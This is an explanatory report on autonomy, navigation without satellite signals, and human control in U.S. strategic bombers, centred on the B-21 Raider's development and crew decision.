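# Autonomy and uncrewed aircraft in next-generation bombers: safety and human control

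## What do autonomous navigation and uncrewed wingmen add to a bomber?

A strategic bomber is a large, long-range aircraft that carries bombs or missiles to targets deep inside another country. The United States flies three types, the B-52, the B-1B and the B-2, and is testing a fourth, Northrop Grumman's B-21 Raider. The B-21 will be nuclear-capable, or "dual-capable", meaning it can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *B-21 Raider* fact sheet describes an aircraft "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations", and planners have considered pairing it with wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside it.

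Autonomous navigation and route planning would reduce the crew's work on very long flights and let the aircraft continue its mission when an enemy cuts its radio links and satellite signals. Uncrewed wingmen could add sensors and weapons without adding people. These additions don't by themselves determine how much people still control, because software can take over one of a bomber's jobs without changing the others. Which jobs it takes over matters a good deal when the bomber carries nuclear weapons.

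### The job of a penetrating bomber

The B-52, which entered service in 1955, can launch cruise missiles from far outside the defences around a target, a method called stand-off attack. Northrop designed the B-2 as a penetrating bomber, which can also fly through those defences and release its weapons close to the target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026), the B-2's flying-wing shape, composite structure and coating reduce its radar cross section, the measure of how large an object looks to a radar. In June 2025 the Air Force used seven of its twenty B-2s to strike Iranian nuclear facilities. The B-2 can carry the Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a bomb for deeply buried targets, and a crew has to fly a bomb like that most of the way to its target.

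The Air Force wants the B-21 to carry both stand-off missiles and bombs for direct attack, and will keep the B-52 as its heavy missile carrier. FOX6's *Air Force's new nuclear-capable bomber takes flight as Pentagon races against China* names Chinese and Russian air defences among those that the new bomber's stealth should defeat. Stealth shortens the distance at which radar can detect an aircraft but doesn't make it invisible. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, said that even the most sophisticated defences "will struggle to detect a B-21" (quoted by Dickens in *AIRFRAME*, an Air Force magazine article). Because they may still detect it, planners work out in advance a path that keeps the aircraft away from known radars. If an unexpected radar appears, a person or software must quickly find a new path that keeps the aircraft hidden and leaves enough fuel to reach a tanker.

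An enemy can jam satellite navigation signals and radio links, and a stealth bomber's crew has reason to avoid transmitting because any transmission may reveal the aircraft. A crewed bomber can manage without advice from headquarters, but a pilot on the ground cannot fly an uncrewed one without a working link. A penetrating bomber with nobody aboard would therefore have to be autonomous for much of its flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the same reason for military interest in autonomous weapons generally, which is that they could operate where poor or absent communications might stop other systems.

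Fatigue is another reason to automate routine tasks. B-2 sorties sometimes last several days, as Trevithick notes in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (2026), and the cockpit has a small cot where one pilot sleeps while the other flies. The B-21, for which the Air Force settled on two pilots in July 2026, will also have room for crew rest. While one pilot sleeps, the other has to run the whole aircraft, so any routine task that software can handle reduces that pilot's workload.

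### What "autonomous" means

Automation carries out a fixed procedure, such as holding the height and heading that a pilot has set on an autopilot. Autonomy means choosing between courses of action as conditions change. Shield AI makes roughly this distinction when it markets Hivemind, its software for piloting aircraft. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* quotes the company as saying that Hivemind goes beyond traditional autopilots by rerouting around no-fly zones and responding to unexpected conditions. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and the boundary is blurry, since an autopilot that can also pick a diversion airfield falls somewhere between the two.

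Engineers divide an aircraft's autonomy into two layers. Flight autonomy software keeps the aircraft stable, on course and clear of obstacles. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter programmes for the Air Force, described it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". Mission autonomy software selects tactics, positions and tasks within the orders that people give it. One example of this division is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the Air Force's uncrewed, semi-autonomous jet designed to fly with crewed aircraft. A human operator gives a CCA a basic direction, such as to take off, and the mission software turns it into commands that the flight software carries out.

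Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* explains that keeping the layers apart lets the Air Force update the mission software often without putting airworthiness at risk. In the flight it describes, a CCA prototype, the YFQ-44A, switched in the air from Shield AI's mission software to that of its manufacturer, Anduril. The separation reduces the chance that a bad tactical update will crash the aircraft, but it doesn't stop the update from sending the aircraft to the wrong place.

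Other terms describe the human's role. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. The Department of Defense applies both phrases to weapons and adds a third, "out of the loop", for a weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Its "in the loop" category is broader than the everyday phrase suggests because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, it includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after a person has chosen the target. A human on the loop also needs enough time to react and a working connection. A pilot in the cockpit has that connection by default, but a supervisor on the ground may lose it to jamming and be unable to send a stop command.

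### A ladder of functions

A bomber has no single level of autonomy, because software does more in some functions than in others. The functions below are ordered by how close they come to the use of force.

1. Stabilising the aircraft. The B-2 has no tail to hold its nose straight, so flight computers adjust its control surfaces continuously. Nobody proposes giving this job back to the pilots.

2. Navigating. A bomber crossing the Pacific can find its position by inertial navigation, which means working it out from measured accelerations and rotations without outside signals. It corrects the result with satellite fixes while it can get them, and the autopilot holds the planned track.

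3. Replanning a route. A radar comes on beside the planned path, and software computes a detour. It may show the detour to the crew or simply fly it, and those are very different degrees of autonomy. In TWZ's *Coders In Fighter Squadrons Likely Coming As Drone Revolution Looms*, an Air Force officer named Jobe rated automatic routing and fuel planning on uncrewed aircraft as already "pretty good". Fuel is an easier problem than a hidden radar.

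4. Managing sensors. Software on a bomber can choose where to point the radar and combine what several sensors pick up into one picture. The load on the crew is real. When the general then commanding the bomber force proposed replacing one B-21 pilot with a weapons officer in August 2025, his stated reason, according to Defense Daily's *B-21 May Move From Two Pilots To One Pilot, One WSO*, was to make it easier to combine radar, electromagnetic-spectrum, sensor and battle-management data.

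5. Directing other aircraft. A bomber crew could tell an uncrewed escort to hold formation or to scout ahead, and leave the flying to the escort's own software. For the B-21 this remains a proposal. While Frank Kendall was Air Force Secretary, the service dropped the idea of an uncrewed partner of similar size, because taking the crew out of a large aircraft saves little money, as FLYING's *Air Force Backs Off Pairing B-21 Bomber With Combat Drone* reported. Smaller aircraft such as the CCA are still under discussion.

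6. Releasing a conventional weapon. A crew drops a bomb fitted with a JDAM kit, a guidance tail that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. People choose the fixed target and decide on the release; after that the tail steers by satellite and inertial navigation, as Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Begins Combat-Focused Testing of B-21 Raider* describes.

7. Releasing a nuclear weapon. A B-2 crew can drop a B61 nuclear bomb, but only on a valid order that begins with the president.

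An aircraft or weapon can be autonomous in one of these functions without being autonomous in the others. The B-52's nuclear-armed cruise missiles have flown themselves to their targets for decades, but people still decide whether to launch them. An uncrewed escort can work in a similar way. Air & Space Forces Magazine has described a scheme in which people stay on the loop while autonomous teammates fly and manoeuvre, but must consent to any use of weapons. American policy allows such mixtures. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2018 government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, explains that what is appropriate can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system". So even if the B-21 can take off, cross an ocean and land with an empty cockpit,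 that doesn't determine who would release its weapons.

In practice, the functions affect one another. A pilot who approves a strike relies on a picture that the sensor software assembled and a position that the navigation system calculated. If either is wrong, a human has still approved the strike, but on false information. Counting the decisions left to people is therefore a poor way to measure human control unless one also considers what they know when they decide.

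### Where the B-21 stands in December 2026

The B-21 is still in development. The first aircraft began flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California in November 2023, and a second joined it in September 2025. Trevithick reported in *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon* (2026) that these were the only two known to be flying in mid-November 2026, out of a planned test force of six. By the end of July, one of them had made more than 200 test flights, according to the Congressional Research Service. Testing has recently shifted from how the aircraft flies to what it can do in combat. The Air Force announced a refuelling test with a tanker in April 2026. In June it began operational testing, which examines whether ordinary crews could fight with the aircraft, while developmental testing continued.

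On 13 November 2026 the Air Force announced the B-21's first weapon release, which had taken place the previous week. It described the weapon only as conventional, and a spokesperson cited operational security in declining to give DefenseScoop more detail (*Air Force validates B-21 Raider weapons release after test*, 2026). The Air Force presented the test as proof of the bomber's "strike capability", but one release of an unnamed weapon is limited evidence for that. The test gives outsiders no evidence about the bomber's ability to deliver nuclear weapons, for which it needs separate certification.

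The first operational B-21 should reach Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027. Gen. Dale White, who manages the programme, repeated that date in July (Stassis, *B-21 Raiders set to be 'on the ramp' at Ellsworth*, 2026), and the Air Force confirmed it in November. Later bases will be Whiteman in Missouri and Dyess in Texas. The Air Force also hopes to declare the bomber operational, meaning ready for war, in 2027. Trevithick calls it "an aggressive ask" to do so within a year of the first weapon release with two aircraft in the air. The test aircraft offer a partial fallback, since the Air Force has said it could quickly configure them for combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

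The Air Force's target is at least 100 B-21s. It plans to publish a new figure in 2027, which observers widely expect to be larger, and some experts want at least 200 stealth bombers in all. According to Cook's *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone* (2026), the B-21 should carry two nuclear weapons, the AGM-181 Long Range Stand Off weapon (LRSO), which is a cruise missile still in development, and the B61-12 gravity bomb. The crew could fire the missile from a distance but would have to fly through enemy defences to drop the bomb.

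### What is public about its autonomy

Officials have said little about autonomy in the B-21, and most of what they have said concerns its crew. The Air Force says the design accommodates uncrewed flight, the crew will be two pilots, and the aircraft has an open systems architecture, which lets engineers add new software and equipment without redesigning the whole aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials have reportedly said the B-21 could fly without a crew, although the Air Force is concentrating on crewed operations.

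"Accommodate" here could mean that the necessary equipment is already aboard, or only that the designers left space and connections for it. Trevithick cites a heavily redacted 2015 Pentagon audit that does not resolve the ambiguity, since it points to a desire for an optionally crewed mode (one in which the aircraft can fly with or without people on board) "or the means to rapidly integrate one".

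Analysts have filled some of the gap by inference. When news emerged that the Air Force was considering a single pilot, TWZ, the defence news site where Trevithick is an editor, saw strong signs that the design already included a high level of automation and AI. It suggested that a virtual co-pilot might advise the crew whether to attack, jam or avoid a threat along the route. The reasoning is sensible, since a single pilot would need a good deal of help from software on such missions. But it rests on a staffing proposal that the Air Force has since rejected, rather than on anything outsiders have seen.

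The rest is classified or at least unpublished. The programme was highly secret until 2015, and the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force B-21 Raider Long-Range Strike Bomber* (2021) noted that technical specifications were still not public. The Air Force's public descriptions of the bomber do not explain which functions its software performs, how it would respond to a new threat, or what it would do if the crew stopped responding. Far more is public about the CCA, including the names of two companies that supply its mission software, but nothing in the public descriptions of the bomber supports inferring its design from the CCA's.

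## How does a bomber navigate when satellite signals are lost?

The Air Force's public descriptions of the B-21 leave out its navigation system, but more is known about the B-2's. *The B-2 Navigation System*, an unclassified paper by Atkinson, Agnew and Miller from the Air Force's B-2 programme, describes it in detail. The paper was written when engineers were only beginning to add GPS, the American satellite navigation system. It lists jamming, the loss of satellites and "nuclear scintillation", a disturbance of radio signals by nuclear explosions, as ways a bomber could lose GPS. GPS improves the B-2's navigation while it is available, but in each of these cases the aircraft falls back on instruments that measure its own motion and a telescope that tracks stars.

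When a satellite signal is false rather than missing, the receiver still produces a position, but it is wrong. To cope with this, an aircraft needs a way to detect wrong positions.

### How inertial error grows

An inertial navigation system starts from a known position, usually the aircraft's parking place. Accelerometers measure the forces on the aircraft along three axes, and gyroscopes measure how fast it rotates about each. Many times a second, a computer adds up the rotations to work out which way the aircraft is pointing. It uses this direction to convert the accelerometer readings into north, east and down components, and removes the effect of gravity. It then adds up the remaining accelerations to get speed, and adds up the speed to get distance. The system neither sends nor receives signals, so an enemy cannot jam or detect it.

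Adding up the measurements also adds up their errors. *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a course reading from the US Air Force Test Pilot School, gives the example of an accelerometer that reads 0.02 metres per second squared too high. The speed error grows in proportion to time. The position error grows at first with the square of time, and reaches 36 metres after one minute.

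Gyroscope errors affect the computed position less directly. If the computer has the aircraft's tilt wrong by a hundredth of a degree, it subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction, leaving a false horizontal acceleration of about 1.7 millimetres per second squared. If uncorrected for an hour, that would put the computed position 11 km out.

In an inertial navigation system, the curve of the Earth keeps the error from a tilted level reference from growing without limit. As an aircraft flies, the direction of "level" turns by one degree for every 60 nautical miles, and the computer turns its reference to match. If the reference is tilted, the computer mistakes part of gravity for acceleration and calculates false motion. It turns the reference to match this motion too, which reduces the tilt. The correction overshoots and then reverses, so the error swings back and forth with a period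 of 84.4 minutes. Engineers call this the Schuler oscillation, after Maximilian Schuler, who derived the period from the Earth's radius and gravity.

The oscillation keeps the effect of a steady accelerometer error within bounds. It can't do the same for a gyroscope with a constant bias, meaning one that reports a small rotation when there is none, because the bias keeps adding new tilt. The standard approximation for the resulting position error is

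error ≈ ε × R × [t − sin(ωt)/ω]

where ε is the bias in radians per hour, R is the Earth's radius (about 6,370 km), t is the time in hours and ω is the rate of the Schuler oscillation, about 4.47 radians per hour.

A gyroscope bias of 0.01 degrees (0.000175 radians) an hour, multiplied by the Earth's radius, gives a position error of about 1.1 km for each hour of flight. The error reaches about 6.7 km after six hours and 33 km after 30 hours. The sine term changes these figures by at most 0.25 km in either direction, so a linear estimate is good enough for a long flight.

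The customary drift limit for a "navigation-grade" gyroscope is 0.01 degrees an hour. *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters* (Wheeler, Chamoun and colleagues, 2022) traces this limit to geometry. One nautical mile over the ground is a sixtieth of a degree of arc, so a gyroscope must drift less than about that much each hour to keep the position error below one nautical mile an hour. The textbook *Strapdown Inertial Navigation Technology* gives that error rate as typical of commercial aircraft. On many ocean routes, American rules require an airliner's navigation to be accurate to within 10 nautical miles 95% of the time, which a system with that error rate can just achieve over ten hours.

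Technicians can measure and subtract the constant part of a real gyroscope's bias, but the rest wanders at random, so 6.7 km is better read as the size of a likely error than as a prediction. Wheeler and colleagues also show that the drift figure engineers usually quote, the lowest point on a standard laboratory noise plot, does not capture how long each wander lasts. Two gyroscopes with the same quoted drift can therefore produce quite different position errors.

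### Stars, radar and terrain

Better instruments slow the drift, but removing it requires outside information, and the oldest source is the sky. *The electromechanical angle computer inside the B-52 bomber's star tracker* (2026) describes a system from the early 1960s that locked a small telescope onto a star and gave the B-52's heading to a tenth of a degree. The navigator could also use it to find the aircraft's position. If a star would be 50 degrees above the horizon at the navigator's estimated position, but the telescope measures 51, the aircraft is 60 nautical miles closer to the point beneath that star than estimated. This puts the aircraft somewhere on a line across the map. A second star gives another line, and the aircraft should be where the two cross. A third star's line should pass through the same point, and the size of any gap shows how accurate the fix is.

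Later star trackers are much more accurate. According to *Northrop has GPS-aided stellar INS* (Donald, 2007), the one Northrop Grumman began delivering for the RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft gives heading to 20 arc seconds, which is eighteen times better than a tenth of a degree.

The B-2's designers chose a star tracker because of stealth. The B-52 and B-1B corrected their inertial systems with radar, which measures speed over the ground and the position of known landmarks. As Atkinson and colleagues explain, repeated radar transmissions did not suit the B-2, which was meant to cross enemy territory unseen. Its radar can still supply updates, but in cruise the aircraft normally uses only the stars and its inertial units. The Aviationist's *Let's Have Another Look At The B-2's Air Data Ports* (2021) says only that the B-2 "is believed" to carry a modified version of the NAS-26 tracker, so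 the exact model is an inference.

Star tracking also depends on precise time and on knowing which way is straight down. Because the Earth turns beneath the stars, a clock error of one second at the equator shifts the computed position by about 460 metres. The B-2 has a separate unit to supply precise time. Mountains and dense rock tilt the local vertical slightly, and each arc second of tilt shifts the computed position by about 31 metres. The B-2 corrects for this in flight using a stored map of gravity disturbances. If cloud hides the stars, the system drifts as a good inertial unit would until they reappear.

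In terrain matching, a radar altimeter measures the rise and fall of the ground below, and a computer searches a stored elevation map for the same profile. The B-52's cruise missiles have used this method since the 1980s. It emits less energy than scanning the landscape ahead, but it doesn't work over the sea. Cameras can match the ground against stored images without emitting anything, but they need a clear view of recognisable features, so they don't work through cloud, on many nights, or over oceans and some deserts.

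### Magnetic maps and the recent flight tests

Most recent testing has been of magnetic navigation. Rocks in the Earth's crust strengthen or weaken the magnetic field by roughly 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, compared with a main field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. These variations are stable, and surveyors have mapped many of them, partly to look for minerals. An aircraft can measure the field along its path and estimate its position by matching the measurements to the map. This method works without light and doesn't require the aircraft to emit any signals.

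Magnetic navigation is difficult because the aircraft is magnetic too. Interference from its metal and electronics can be 100 to 1,000 times stronger than the signal used to navigate, as Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*. They work for Q-CTRL, the Australian company that makes the system they tested. The system's sensor is called "quantum" because it shines light through rubidium vapour and measures the magnetic field from the way the atoms' spins precess. Software estimates the aircraft's own magnetism during the flight and subtracts it.

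In February 2025 they flew a Cessna 208B more than 6,700 km near Griffith in New South Wales, using satellite positions only to measure the errors afterwards. These are their results with the magnetic sensor inside the aircraft:

| Distance flown | Height | Speed information | Inertial error | Error with magnetic fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 km | 3,600 ft | Velocity in three dimensions | 319 m | 22 m |
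| 365 km | 3,600 ft | Airspeed only | 19.3 km | 515 m |
| 300 km | 15,000–19,000 ft | Airspeed only | 40 km | 2 km |

The lower rows of the table are a better guide than the 22-metre result in the paper's abstract, because an aircraft that had really lost its satellite signals would have only airspeed to work with. At 15,000 feet and above, the error was about 2 km. It was also about 2 km on a flight with the sensor mounted outside, away from most of the interference, which suggests that height and the map limited accuracy there. Crustal variations fade with distance from the ground, and bombers usually cruise higher than these flights.

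The company also reports that its system beat the inertial unit by up to 46 times. This comparison makes the system look better than it should, so the errors in metres are more informative. The inertial unit's specification gives an initial gyroscope bias below 0.01 degrees an hour, which alone should add about a kilometre of error an hour. Yet in the airspeed-only runs, the unit was 19 to 40 km out after a few hundred kilometres. Wind is a likely reason, since airspeed measures motion through the air and not over the ground.

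Muradoğlu and colleagues say they still have to validate the system over water, at airliner cruising heights and in hard manoeuvres. A later American test covered some of these conditions. In June 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, flew a Honeywell magnetic system on an Embraer 170 jet between Puget Sound and southern Alaska. Officials quoted in *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* (Harper, 2026) said that after 4 hours 23 minutes over the ocean without GPS, the system had improved accuracy by 89% compared with traditional backup methods, but they gave no figure in metres. Assuming, for illustration, that the backup drifted by a nautical mile an hour, an 89% cut would reduce an error of 8.1 km to about 0.9 km. The unit planned to repeat the test on a C-17 military transport before the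 end of 2026.

Northrop Grumman, the B-21's manufacturer, has also tried the technique. *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations* (D'Urso, 2026) reports a summer 2026 flight test of a SandboxAQ sensor system on Lumberjack, a small uncrewed aircraft. The press release in Seapower Magazine, *Northrop Grumman’s Lumberjack Proves Quantum-Enabled Flight Capabilities* (2026), emphasizes that the test came just one month after the two companies set the goal. That speed is some evidence that the equipment is easy to install, but not that Northrop Grumman intends to use it on a bomber.

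Star trackers and radar updates are documented bomber equipment, while magnetic navigation is experimental and publicly documented only on other aircraft. For a penetrating bomber, the magnetic maps may be a bigger obstacle than the sensors. Public global maps have a resolution of about 3 km and limited ocean coverage, and some of the surveys behind them predate satellite navigation. A country that expects an American bomber attack is also unlikely to let American aircraft survey its interior to improve the maps.

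### How a computer weighs a fix

Every fix has an error of its own, so the computer has to decide how far to move its estimate towards it. The B-2 and most modern aircraft use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each piece of information by its uncertainty. Jurado, in *Navigation and State Estimation*, a set of Test Pilot School course slides, gives the version for a single dimension:

K = P / (P + R)

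P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the predicted position, and R is the variance of the fix. The computer moves its estimate from the prediction towards the fix by a fraction K of the distance between the two. In one of Jurado's exercises, the prediction is 1,000 metres with a variance of 25, and the fix is 1,010 metres with a variance of 9. K is therefore 25/(25 + 9), or 0.74. The new estimate is 1,007.4 metres, and its typical error falls from 5 metres to 2.6.

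Before using a position fix, the computer can test whether it is plausible. It divides the difference between the fix and the predicted position by that difference's expected standard deviation, and rejects the fix if the result is too large. A limit of 1.96 accepts 95% of good fixes.

After six hours without a fix, the bomber's expected error is 6.7 km, taken here as one standard deviation along one direction. A fix then arrives with a stated accuracy of 100 metres, but it is actually wrong by 5 km. The test accepts any gap of up to 13.1 km between the fix and the inertial position. If the inertial position is exactly right, the gap is 5 km and the false fix passes. If the inertial position is off by 6.7 km in the opposite direction, the gap is 11.7 km and the fix still passes.

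K is then 0.9998, so the computer moves its estimate almost exactly onto the false position and reduces the stated uncertainty from a realistic 6.7 km to 100 metres. The crew now has a position that is 5 km wrong but appears precise. If a correct fix with the same stated accuracy arrives next, it will differ from the new estimate by about 35 times the expected spread, and the same test will reject it.

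A long gap between fixes is therefore dangerous both because the position estimate drifts and because the test is weakest when the first new fix arrives. If star tracking had kept the uncertainty to half a kilometre, the same 5 km error would have been nearly ten times the expected spread, and the computer would have rejected it.

### Navigation integrity

Accuracy is how close a calculated position is to the true position, while navigation integrity is how far the system can be trusted to warn when the calculated position is wrong. A Kalman filter's uncertainty estimate can't provide that warning, because the filter calculates it assuming that every sensor is working as expected.

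*Block 8 — Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI*, another reading from the same course, describes a common remedy. The computer runs several smaller filters alongside the main one, and each leaves out one sensor. If a sensor goes wrong, the filter that excludes it stays clean and begins to disagree with the others. From these filters the computer also calculates a protection level, a distance that should contain the true error even when one sensor is faulty:

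protection level = n × √(north variance + east variance)

For 99% confidence, the course sets n at 2.576. Suppose the bomber's typical errors are the same to the north and to the east. After the false fix, the main filter's figures would give a protection level of 0.36 km, far too small to contain the 5 km error. A filter that left out the fix would still have a typical error of 6.7 km in each direction, giving a protection level of 24 km. The larger figure is unwelcome over enemy territory, but it accurately reflects how uncertain the aircraft's position is. The course uses the term "hazardous misleading information" for the dangerous case in which the real error exceeds the protection level and nothing has flagged it.

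A stricter test detects faults sooner but rejects more good measurements. In one of the course's exercises, the error in one satellite's range grows by 3 metres a second against a normal spread of 5 metres. A test that raises a false alarm 0.3% of the time catches it after about five seconds. Tightening the limit to two standard deviations cuts that to 3.3 seconds, but the test then rejects nearly 5% of good measurements. A bomber in mid-ocean with few sources left should rarely discard good measurements. Certifiers would want to see how the designers had chosen the limit.

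Comparing two navigation sources reveals an error only if it doesn't affect both in the same way. The B-2 compares a star-aided inertial unit with a second inertial unit. If they diverge, its software separates them and selects the better solution, though Atkinson and colleagues note that an operator can overrule the choice. But both units use instruments of the same make and quality, and both take their starting position from a third system. A mistake in that position would appear in both units, so comparing them would not reveal it. Stars, radar landmarks and satellites make better checks on each other because they depend on different things. Even these sources can be linked, however. A star tracker that took its time from GPS would not be fully independent of GPS.

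When two navigation sources disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. A crew can check by taking a radar fix, which risks detection, or by looking for a coastline. On an uncrewed flight without a radio link, software would have to decide which source to trust without human help.

### Replanning a route around threats

With a position and a map of known radars, software can also change the route. Planning programs typically divide the airspace into a grid and search for the chain of short legs with the lowest total cost. A simple cost for each leg might be

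cost = a × detection risk + b × fuel + c × delay

where planners choose the weights a, b and c before the flight. Other requirements work better as fixed limits, such as enough fuel to reach the tanker, safe clearance above the ground, and borders the aircraft must not cross. The software simply discards any route that breaks one. This choice has consequences. If programmers enter a border as a cost, the software will send the aircraft across it whenever the risk on the permitted side becomes high enough. The Air Force's public descriptions of the B-21 do not say how its software treats borders.

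A detour can use little extra fuel. Moving 20 km to one side and back adds only about 2 km to the flight if each leg covers 200 km of the original route, and less than 8 km if each covers 50 km. Detection risk is much harder to calculate. A radar's range against an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross section, so a sixteen-fold increase in cross section doubles the range. A stealth aircraft's cross section also changes with the radar's viewing angle. A detour can therefore take the bomber farther from a radar and still make it easier to detect, by exposing a less stealthy side. The planner needs a good model of the aircraft as well as the location and type of each radar, but a radar that has not been transmitting may be missing from the map.

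Navigation errors also carry the aircraft off its planned route. If its estimated position is 5 km wrong, an aircraft meant to pass 10 km outside a radar's reach may pass only 5 km outside it, while the cockpit display shows it exactly on course. Near a border, where a stray bomber could be mistaken for an attack, the planner should keep a margin at least as wide as the protection level. In the six-hour example, that would be 24 km, unless the crew could get a position fix they had reason to trust.

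The best route for navigation may not be the best one for avoiding detection. Magnetic fixes are better over ground with strong magnetic variations, and *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) cites work from 2024 and 2026 on choosing paths that improve these fixes.

A crew can quickly check whether the new route leaves enough fuel, gets them there on time, stays on the right side of a border and avoids the radars on the display. They can also ask for the second-best route and see what they would give up by taking it. They can't recalculate the detection risk in their heads, and they may have little time, because a bomber flying at 900 km an hour covers 50 km in 200 seconds. A useful display would show which radar caused the detour, how old the report of that radar is and how large the protection level was when the software planned the route.

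## Why will the B-21 carry two pilots when uncrewed flight was a requirement?

Someone has to be awake to check a detour that software proposes, which is hard to guarantee on a flight that lasts a day and a half. The Air Force's answer for the B-21 is a crew of two pilots, which it announced on 9 July 2026. This is consistent with its requirement, set before it chose a manufacturer, that the bomber be able to fly without a crew, because the plan since at least 2015 has been for people to fly it first.

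### A requirement without a public date

Robert Gates, the Defense Secretary who approved the programme in 2011, said the new bomber "will have the option of being remotely piloted", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A pilot on the ground flies a remotely piloted aircraft by radio link. Such an aircraft needs less autonomy than one that flies itself but depends far more on communications, so Gates's phrase and the later word "unmanned" could describe quite different aircraft.

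The best primary evidence of the requirement is a redacted audit by the Pentagon's Inspector General, dated 8 September 2015. The War Zone's *Document Confirms B-21 To Be Delivered Optionally Manned And Nuclear Capable* published extracts from it. One of the few requirements still legible is that the aircraft be capable of "manned and unmanned operations". An attached directive from the Secretary of Defense contains the same words and orders the Air Force to balance range, payload and survivability against production cost. BloombergQuint's *Secret $97 Billion Bomber Praised by Pentagon's Watchdog* (2017) also lists an option to fly uncrewed missions among the requirements in the audit.

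The extracts show that Congress wanted the bomber to be able to carry nuclear weapons when it first became operational, and to be certified for them two years later. They give no date for uncrewed flight, though one may be redacted. The War Zone took the requirement to mean that uncrewed flight would come early in the bomber's career. In *Air Force Bomber Contract Awarded*, Congressional Research Service analyst Gertler (2015) had already described a slower schedule, in which the first aircraft would have crews and uncrewed operation would be possible "several years after" the Air Force declared the bomber operational. The Air Force doesn't expect to field its first B-21s until 2027, so on Gertler's schedule an uncrewed B-21 would be unlikely before about 2030.

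Cost may explain part of the delay. The Pentagon set a target of $550 million per aircraft in 2010 dollars and could disqualify a bid that missed it. Gertler also says the open systems architecture allowed the Air Force to put off expensive work on sensors and other subsystems. No public source confirms that the equipment for uncrewed flight was among the deferred items, but a bidder under that price limit had good reason to leave room for that equipment and build it later.

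Official statements since then fit this reading. When Northrop Grumman unveiled the aircraft in December 2022, Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told AFP, in a report carried by SpaceWar, that it was "provisioned for the possibility" of uncrewed flight, but that there had been no decision to fly without a crew. A month later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-21* (2023) quoted Andrew Hunter, then head of Air Force acquisition, who confirmed that the contract called for an "optionally manned" aircraft but said the focus was clearly on crewed operations. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Gen. Stephen Davis, the new head of Global Strike Command, which runs the bomber force, whether the B-21 would still be optionally crewed. "That's a future capability for the aircraft," Davis replied in The War Zone's *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command’s Top General*. He didn't say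 when, or how much of the equipment is already aboard.

### One pilot or two

While uncrewed flight was still in the future, the Air Force was arguing about who should sit in the B-21's two seats. On 15 August 2025 Gen. Thomas Bussiere, Davis's predecessor, sent a memo to the service's leaders and the head of US Strategic Command proposing one pilot and one weapon systems officer, a specialist who runs an aircraft's sensors and weapons. The War Zone's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* quotes the memo's list of six skills the bomber would demand: airmanship, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets), electromagnetic spectrum operations, sensor management, battle management and "agile replanning in combat".

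Accounts differ on whether the memo was a decision or a recommendation. Bussiere wrote that the B-21 "will be crewed" this way, and Exchange Monitor's *B-21 to have two pilots instead of one in pilot transition program* treats the memo as an approved direction that the Air Force later reversed. Lt. Gen. Scott Pleus, then acting vice chief of staff, called it a recommendation and "pre-decisional". Pleus's description seems more accurate, since headquarters later decided otherwise.

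Bussiere's crew would have only one pilot, who would have difficulty sleeping on long missions. The B-2s that struck Iran in June 2025 flew for about 37 hours round trip from Missouri, and the longest B-2 sortie on record lasted more than 44, according to The Aviationist's *B-21 Raider Plan Could See Second Pilot Replaced with WSO* (2025). If take-off, landing, refuelling and the time near enemy defences need both crew members in their seats for 12 of the 37 hours, two pilots can split the other 25, so each gets about 12 hours off duty. A lone pilot would have to stay on duty for all 37 hours or leave the aircraft to software while asleep.

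A weapon systems officer with some flying training would ease the problem. Aviation Week, which first reported the memo, compared the idea to the F-15E fighter, whose weapon systems officers are trained to fly the aircraft in an emergency. But they don't usually need to fly for hours while the pilot sleeps. The B-52 and B-1B aren't much of a precedent either, because they carry two pilots as well as their weapons officers. A B-21 weapon systems officer would need enough skill and recent practice to cruise alone over an ocean, and perhaps to bring the aircraft home if the pilot fell ill, which would take a good part of a pilot's training.

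The Air Force chose a crew of two pilots, which it said in *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* "optimally supports the aircraft's mission profile". It also said it would send selected weapon systems officers and combat systems officers through pilot training and then on to the B-21. It wants to keep their tactical experience, so some of the pilots will have the skills Bussiere asked for. There is a precedent in the B-2, whose pilots, Davis recalled, at first needed experience as navigators or weapon systems officers, a rule the Air Force later dropped.

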